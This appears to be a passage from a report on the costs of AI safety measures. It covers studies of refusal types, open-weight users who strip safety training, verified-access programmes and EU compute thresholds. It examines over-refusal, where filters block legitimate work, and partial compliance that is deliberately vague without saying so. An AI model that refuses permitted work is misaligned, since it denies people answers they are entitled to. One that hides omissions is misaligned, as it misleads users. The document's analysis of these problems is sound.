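Baron and Leshner tested whether people who say no benefit could justify an action keep that absolute answer when they think harder. In one online experiment with 63 people, some participants tried to imagine a benefit great enough to justify an action they might have ruled out, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Among those who did this for half of the items, the share of absolute answers on those items fell from 48% to 34%. It barely changed on the other items (46% to 47%), so people didn't start looking for exceptions on their own.

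Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students, who could think of exceptions to about half of their protected values but changed only about 10% of their answers.

Baron and Leshner, who call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", found that people were more flexible about small risks. In one experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that would bring benefits but might kill some of those who ate it or wipe out wild species. Even in cases where people ruled out any harm at all, they approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in 10 million, but only 7.5% of the time when the chance was one in ten. Another experiment found that the amount of harm mattered about as much for protected values as for others, contrary to what people say.

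They also asked 52 people to choose between cuts to pairs of government programmes. When both programmes served a protected value, participants saw nothing immoral in cutting either one in 66% of cases. But in 23% of cases they said such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither value was protected. Some people may react the same way to a rule that gives up privacy for security, insisting that a cleverer rule would have protected both. They will sometimes be right, because better engineering can remove part of a conflict, as Anthropic's retrained biology classifier did.

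These groups were small and mostly made up of students. The counterexample experiments also pushed people in one direction by asking them to find exceptions to a value but never reasons to hold it more firmly. The results show that people often change their first answer, but not that the second answer is wiser.

### How people judge different kinds of refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate eight chatbot answers each, or 3,840 in all. Before each answer, participants read a question and were told to imagine asking it with either an honest or a malicious motive. For a question about how vaccines work, the honest motive was a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one was a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are useless.

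The researchers compared a full answer with four kinds of refusal. Two declined the request, either without a reason (flat refusal) or with one (explained refusal). Redirection declined the request but offered safer information on a related subject. Partial compliance gave general information and left out anything the user could act on, without disclosing the omission. Half of the participants saw the chatbot answer the honest questions and refuse the malicious ones, and the other half saw the reverse.

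The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published regression.

| Response | Satisfaction | Would use again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

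A flat refusal added 2.85 points of frustration compared with a full answer, while partial compliance added 1.11. A developer who has to withhold something can therefore make the experience much less unpleasant by having the model comply partially instead of refusing outright.

On the figures reported by Zheng and colleagues, people mind a flat refusal more when the user's motive is honest than when it is malicious. Adding up the terms of the paper's more detailed regression gives a flat refusal about 3.1 points for ethical appropriateness when the motive was honest and 4.1 when it was malicious. Satisfaction with a flat refusal was also lower for honest users, at 1.7 against 2.4. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that refusals upset malicious users more, but they appear to rely on some of the regression's terms without adding the rest. They also conclude that motive hardly matters,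 because it explained only 0.04% of the variation in appropriateness ratings, while the kind of response explained about 22%. But that comparison averages over all the responses. People may disapprove of refusing an honest request and approve of refusing a malicious one, and those reactions can cancel out in the average.

Participants liked partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues define as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague. They noticed that they were getting less than a full answer, yet rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with a stated reason. But users aren't told that the answer is deliberately vague, so partial compliance has the same fault as Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research. A developer could instead have the model give the general information and say what is missing, but the experiment didn't include that option.

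Current training may discourage models from giving even general information. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which score answers during training, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last among the types of refusal. The nine language models they tested seldom partially complied.

The experiment doesn't show how much safety people would give up for better answers. Participants rated full answers highest even when imagining a malicious motive, but the questions covered topics such as balanced diets and old jokes, and the researchers had checked that no answer was harmful. Participants were also playing a role. A real patient or security professional has more to lose from a refusal, and a victim of an attack might judge a full answer differently.

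### Polls that leave out the price

At the end of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked participants which of four kinds of request chatbots should refuse, such as requests for private information about someone. They didn't mention the harmless requests that a chatbot might refuse along with them. Pollsters who ask only whether people want AI to be safer similarly leave out what people might have to give up.

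People often support a principle but reject one of its consequences. Baron and Leshner cite an American survey, published in 1983, in which 89% agreed with free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% agreed that groups such as the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan should be allowed to appear on public television. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, since some people may have thought that free speech doesn't include a right to airtime. Still, anyone who saw only the first result would have badly overestimated support for letting such groups on television. Similarly, people who say they want safer AI may oppose a particular measure once they learn that it requires identity checks or blocks medical questions.

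A more useful poll would specify the harm a safety measure does and vary its size. It could ask one random group whether they would accept a filter that wrongly blocks one health question in 1,000 in order to make a biological attack less likely, and ask other groups about one in 100 and one in ten. The rate at which support drops below half would roughly indicate how much wrongful blocking the public would accept. Similar questions could ask about a loss of privacy, or about a filter that makes more mistakes with one dialect than another.

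Surveys are better at finding out which groups feel that a measure threatens something they care about, and how strongly they object, than at judging the measure itself. Even a well-designed poll couldn't settle whether a measure is worth its side effects, because that depends on how many attacks it prevents, which respondents don't know and experts can barely estimate. If 70% of people would give up some answers for fewer attacks, but the filter prevents none, it doesn't offer the trade they accepted. A majority also can't settle whether a measure is fair. If the wrongful refusals fall on 5% of users, most of the people who favor the filter are giving up someone else's answers.

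### People who run their own models

Rules on open-weight models particularly affect people who download the models and run them at home or at work. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines what these users wrote on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum, from March 2023 to January 2025.

Privacy was one of their main reasons for running models locally. One member used a language model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information off other companies' servers. Others wanted a model that wouldn't change without warning, since updates to commercial services had broken their work. Cost was another reason. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest commercial service would have charged $400.

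Many members disliked safety filters, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own limits, and used models without refusals for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play. They saw the ease of removing a model's safety training as an advantage of open weights.

They expected regulation to damage open models. Members often criticized SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They argued that its "kill switch" requirement could not work for a model that anyone can copy. Some suspected that large companies were using safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. Lim and Baron had found a similar suspicion among people with protected values, who thought in 85% of cases that the other side was only looking after itself, compared with 60% among people who opposed an action less absolutely. The members' suspicion may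 still be correct, but we would also expect it from people defending something they refuse to trade.

Members also predicted that a ban would backfire because, if trusted websites stopped hosting open models, people would get them from anonymous sources, where an attacker could have tampered with the files. This is plausible, though there is no evidence from the forum of how many people would do so. Most members who discussed misuse thought that restricting models would achieve little, because some people will always have bad intentions.

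People with such views are strongly overrepresented in the sample. People join the forum because they already like open models, and those who tried one and gave up are less likely to be there. Lee and colleagues also chose the threads with the most comments on each topic, which tend to be the most contentious. Their sample included 9.2% of the forum's commenters. One researcher coded the discussions, and the paper doesn't give the number of members who held each opinion.

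Lee and colleagues recommend that regulators consider how people use a model as well as the scale of its training. They warn that the wrong restrictions could end local use "without meaningfully reducing risk". Their evidence supports the claim about local use much better than the claim about risk, because they studied what users value and did not measure misuse. The posts end six months before the European duties for general-purpose models began, so they record members' fears about regulation more than its effects. People harmed by others' use of open models, for instance to make fake nude images of them, have just as much at stake in these rules, but a forum for enthusiasts is unlikely to include many of them.

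## Remedies: verified access, adjustable thresholds and checks before adoption

People who run their own models can remove a filter that gets in their way, but everyone else has to wait for a developer or a lawmaker to fix the measure. Better training and more precise classifiers have removed many wrongful refusals, but they can't help when a defender and an attacker make the same request. Developers now handle some of those cases by checking who is asking.

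### How verified access works

Verified access means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 requests for working exploit code, 900 from security professionals and 100 from criminals. If the requests look alike, a classifier has to block them all or allow them all. If 80% of the professionals and 2% of the criminals can pass a check, the model can answer 720 professional requests and 2 criminal ones. Compared with blocking everyone, this helps a lot of defenders with a small increase in risk, but 180 requests from professionals still go unanswered.

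Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
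| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Companies that want Red Team Access for their own staff must also prove that they have a security programme and a skilled testing team, and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

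OpenAI calls its verified access programme Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. The Blue tier reduces refusals for defensive work such as malware analysis. The Red tier adds advanced security assessments and specialised models, and only organisations can apply for it. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. But Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so individual defenders have to choose between the best model and one that refuses less.

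Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI also requires that an institution has authorised the research.

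The companies publish few figures on approvals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but the approval rate can't be calculated without the number of applications.

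Anthropic's review times are targets, not measured waits, and in October the target was seven business days for every applicant. In the programme's early months, Claude blocked a security researcher who writes for AppSec Santa (2026) one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon, but this is one person's experience.

### Does verification reduce refusals without helping attackers?

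The best evidence on refusals is that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded much more often after OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues, though verification may not explain all of the improvement. Both companies also warn that approved users will still have some requests refused.

Some of the loss that verified access is meant to repair may be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores for the same underlying model with the public safeguards (Fable 5.2) and with looser ones (Mythos 5.2). On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference that a scientist outside the sensitive fields would hardly notice. Anthropic gives no Fable score for protein design, where the safeguards probably matter much more.

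There is no comparable evidence on whether attackers get more help. Neither company has published how often verified accounts misuse its models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. An identity check might well have admitted some of them, because it confirms who people are and where they work, not what they intend to do.

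*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system modeled on how banks verify customers and then monitor their transactions. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and the developer would screen the model's answers and look for suspicious patterns over time. The paper argues that both parts are needed because identity checks can't detect gradual misuse, and monitoring can't trace misuse to a person if the developer doesn't know who the users are. The combined system would probably catch more attackers, but it would also give the developer a detailed record of what each scientist is working on.

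### Who pays for verification and who is left out

Users already lose some privacy through these checks. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also stores the prompts and answers of most members of its cybersecurity programme. A previously anonymous defender therefore hands over a passport scan and a record of the flaws in an employer's network.

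Verified access offers less to independent workers. A freelance penetration tester can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier as an individual. A small testing firm can join if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. A one-person firm would have to qualify another way, such as by being publicly credited with discovering a software flaw. A user of the coding tool Cursor learned in the support thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* that the programme was open only to enterprise teams on that platform.

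Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but a hospital's security team may be turned away because of its country's government, even though criminals attack hospitals there too.

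Mistakes are hard to correct. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user who had passed Persona's check reported failing verification four or five more times and being told each time to try again. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back.

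Developers can reach some of these people through other companies' products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into tools that security teams already use, and OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 such products and services. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States. The subsidy makes access affordable, but it doesn't help defenders who fail the identity check or live in an excluded region.

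### Adjusting a compute threshold

France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to reduce the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which adjusts the details of a law without reopening all of it. It planned to brief member states in September 2025.

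Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update seven months after that briefing was due. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, but the main changes concerned high-risk systems, sexual images and paperwork for smaller companies.

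Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed the current threshold at the end of 2026. Raising the threshold tenfold would free 53 of them from the presumption of systemic risk, but by the end of 2028 the new threshold would cover 81 models, slightly more than the current one would cover at the end of 2026.

A higher threshold would spare harmless models and dangerous ones alike. Other adjustments try to tell them apart.

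- Rebuttal: the developer shows that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Bengio and other experts favoured adding such a mechanism. European developers can already contest a classification, so a new procedure would need to be faster or clearer to make much difference. It also helps companies that can afford the tests and lawyers.
- Capability tests: compute decides which models to test, and the results decide which duties apply. Suppose a test costs $100,000, the full duties cost $1 million, and 50 of 77 models pass the test. The total bill falls from $77 million to about $35 million (all invented, except the 77). The risk is that a dangerous model passes.
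- Revenue tests: as in California and New York, start-ups escape the heaviest duties, even with a dangerous model.
- Review dates: officials must reconsider the threshold on a fixed schedule. Bommasani and colleagues want a way to replace the measure itself as well as its value, in case compute stops being useful.

The EU's experience supports setting fixed dates for reviewing compute thresholds. The Commission has to revise its threshold as technology advances, but it can decide when. With a fixed date, it would have to make a decision, and companies would know when the rules might change, which matters when they are planning training runs that last months.

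All of these adjustments should reduce the burden on the companies they exempt, but it is unknown whether they also increase the risk the rules were meant to reduce. The evidence consists of forecasts and arguments. No one has published a comparison of incidents or compliance costs before and after a change.

### Checks before adoption

An impact assessment lists the people and values a measure might affect before it takes effect. The AI Act already requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 law amending the Act, lets these organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments and requires the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire. A developer could answer similar questions about a new safety filter.

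Courts in Europe and many other places use a stricter check, the proportionality test, when a government limits a right. The measure has to be

- suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim;
- necessary, meaning that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim as well;
- balanced, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm that remains.

The amending law applies this kind of reasoning to the AI Act's exemption for correcting bias. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, only as far as "strictly necessary". They must show that they couldn't correct the bias with other data, including artificial or anonymised data. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The law also extends this permission to other AI systems and to the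 organisations that use them, so more people can now hold sensitive data to check for discrimination.

The proportionality test is meant for governments, and a private company can usually launch a filter without passing it. There is also little evidence that such checks reduce the side effects of AI safety measures. The best example comes from aviation, where the FAA's calculations counted against a proposed child-seat rule.

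### A broad biology filter worked through

Suppose a developer is considering a biology filter as broad as Fable 5's original one. All the numbers below are invented.

The target risk is a biological attack that someone could carry out only with the stronger model's help. The filter mainly affects access to knowledge, for patients and students, and research. Over a year it diverts 100 million everyday questions to a weaker model, with an average loss of 10 cents each, and 1 million research questions, with an average loss of $40 each. The total loss is

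$10 million + $40 million = $50 million.

An attack would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the damage is $1 trillion. The filter would prevent half of such attacks, since some attackers would get past it or steal the model. If p is the yearly probability of an attack without the filter, the filter breaks even when

p × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $50 million, so p = 1 in 10,000.

Above that probability, the filter does more good than harm. The table changes one assumption at a time.

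| Assumption | Range | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to honest users | $25 million to $100 million | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Share of attacks prevented | 1% to 90% | 1 in 200 to 1 in 18,000 |
| Deaths in an attack | 1,000 to 10 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million |

The number of deaths from an attack matters most here because it is the most uncertain figure. A developer could study blocked requests to estimate the loss to honest users more precisely, but even a perfect estimate would hardly settle the argument, because two people who agree on everything except the number of deaths can reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

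The necessity test is easier to apply because it compares two filters. Suppose a narrower filter lets through 90% of the everyday questions but still blocks the research ones. The number of blocks falls by 89%, but the loss falls by only 18%, from $50 million to $41 million, because the research questions are worth so much more. A count of blocked requests, such as Anthropic's 85% reduction, can greatly overstate how much the harm has fallen.

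If the narrower filter prevents 49% of attacks instead of 50%, the broad one costs an extra $9 million to prevent one more attack in a hundred:

p × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $9 million, so p is about 1 in 1,100.

The narrower filter is then the best choice when p is between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 1,100. Below that range, having no filter is best, and above it, the broad filter is best. If the narrower filter prevents only 40% of attacks, it is never the best choice. The choice therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous requests the narrower filter misses, and Anthropic hasn't published that number for its own revised classifier.

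Whether a filter passes the necessity test also depends on when it is assessed. Fable 5's broad filter could have passed in June, when Anthropic had no narrower one ready, and failed in August.

A dollar total leaves out the value of free inquiry and doesn't show who bears the loss. In this example, researchers send about 1% of the blocked questions but suffer 80% of the harm. Someone who doesn't want to put a dollar value on inquiry could instead record the conflict on Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck's scale.

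Verified access could help the researchers. If it unlocks 80% of their questions, adding it to the narrower filter cuts their loss from $40 million to $8 million a year, saving $32 million. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage without any filter is $100 million a year, so verification is worthwhile if it lets through less than an extra 32% of attacks. If p is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 3%. Developers could roughly estimate how close they are to that limit by hiring testers to apply under false identities and counting how many get in.
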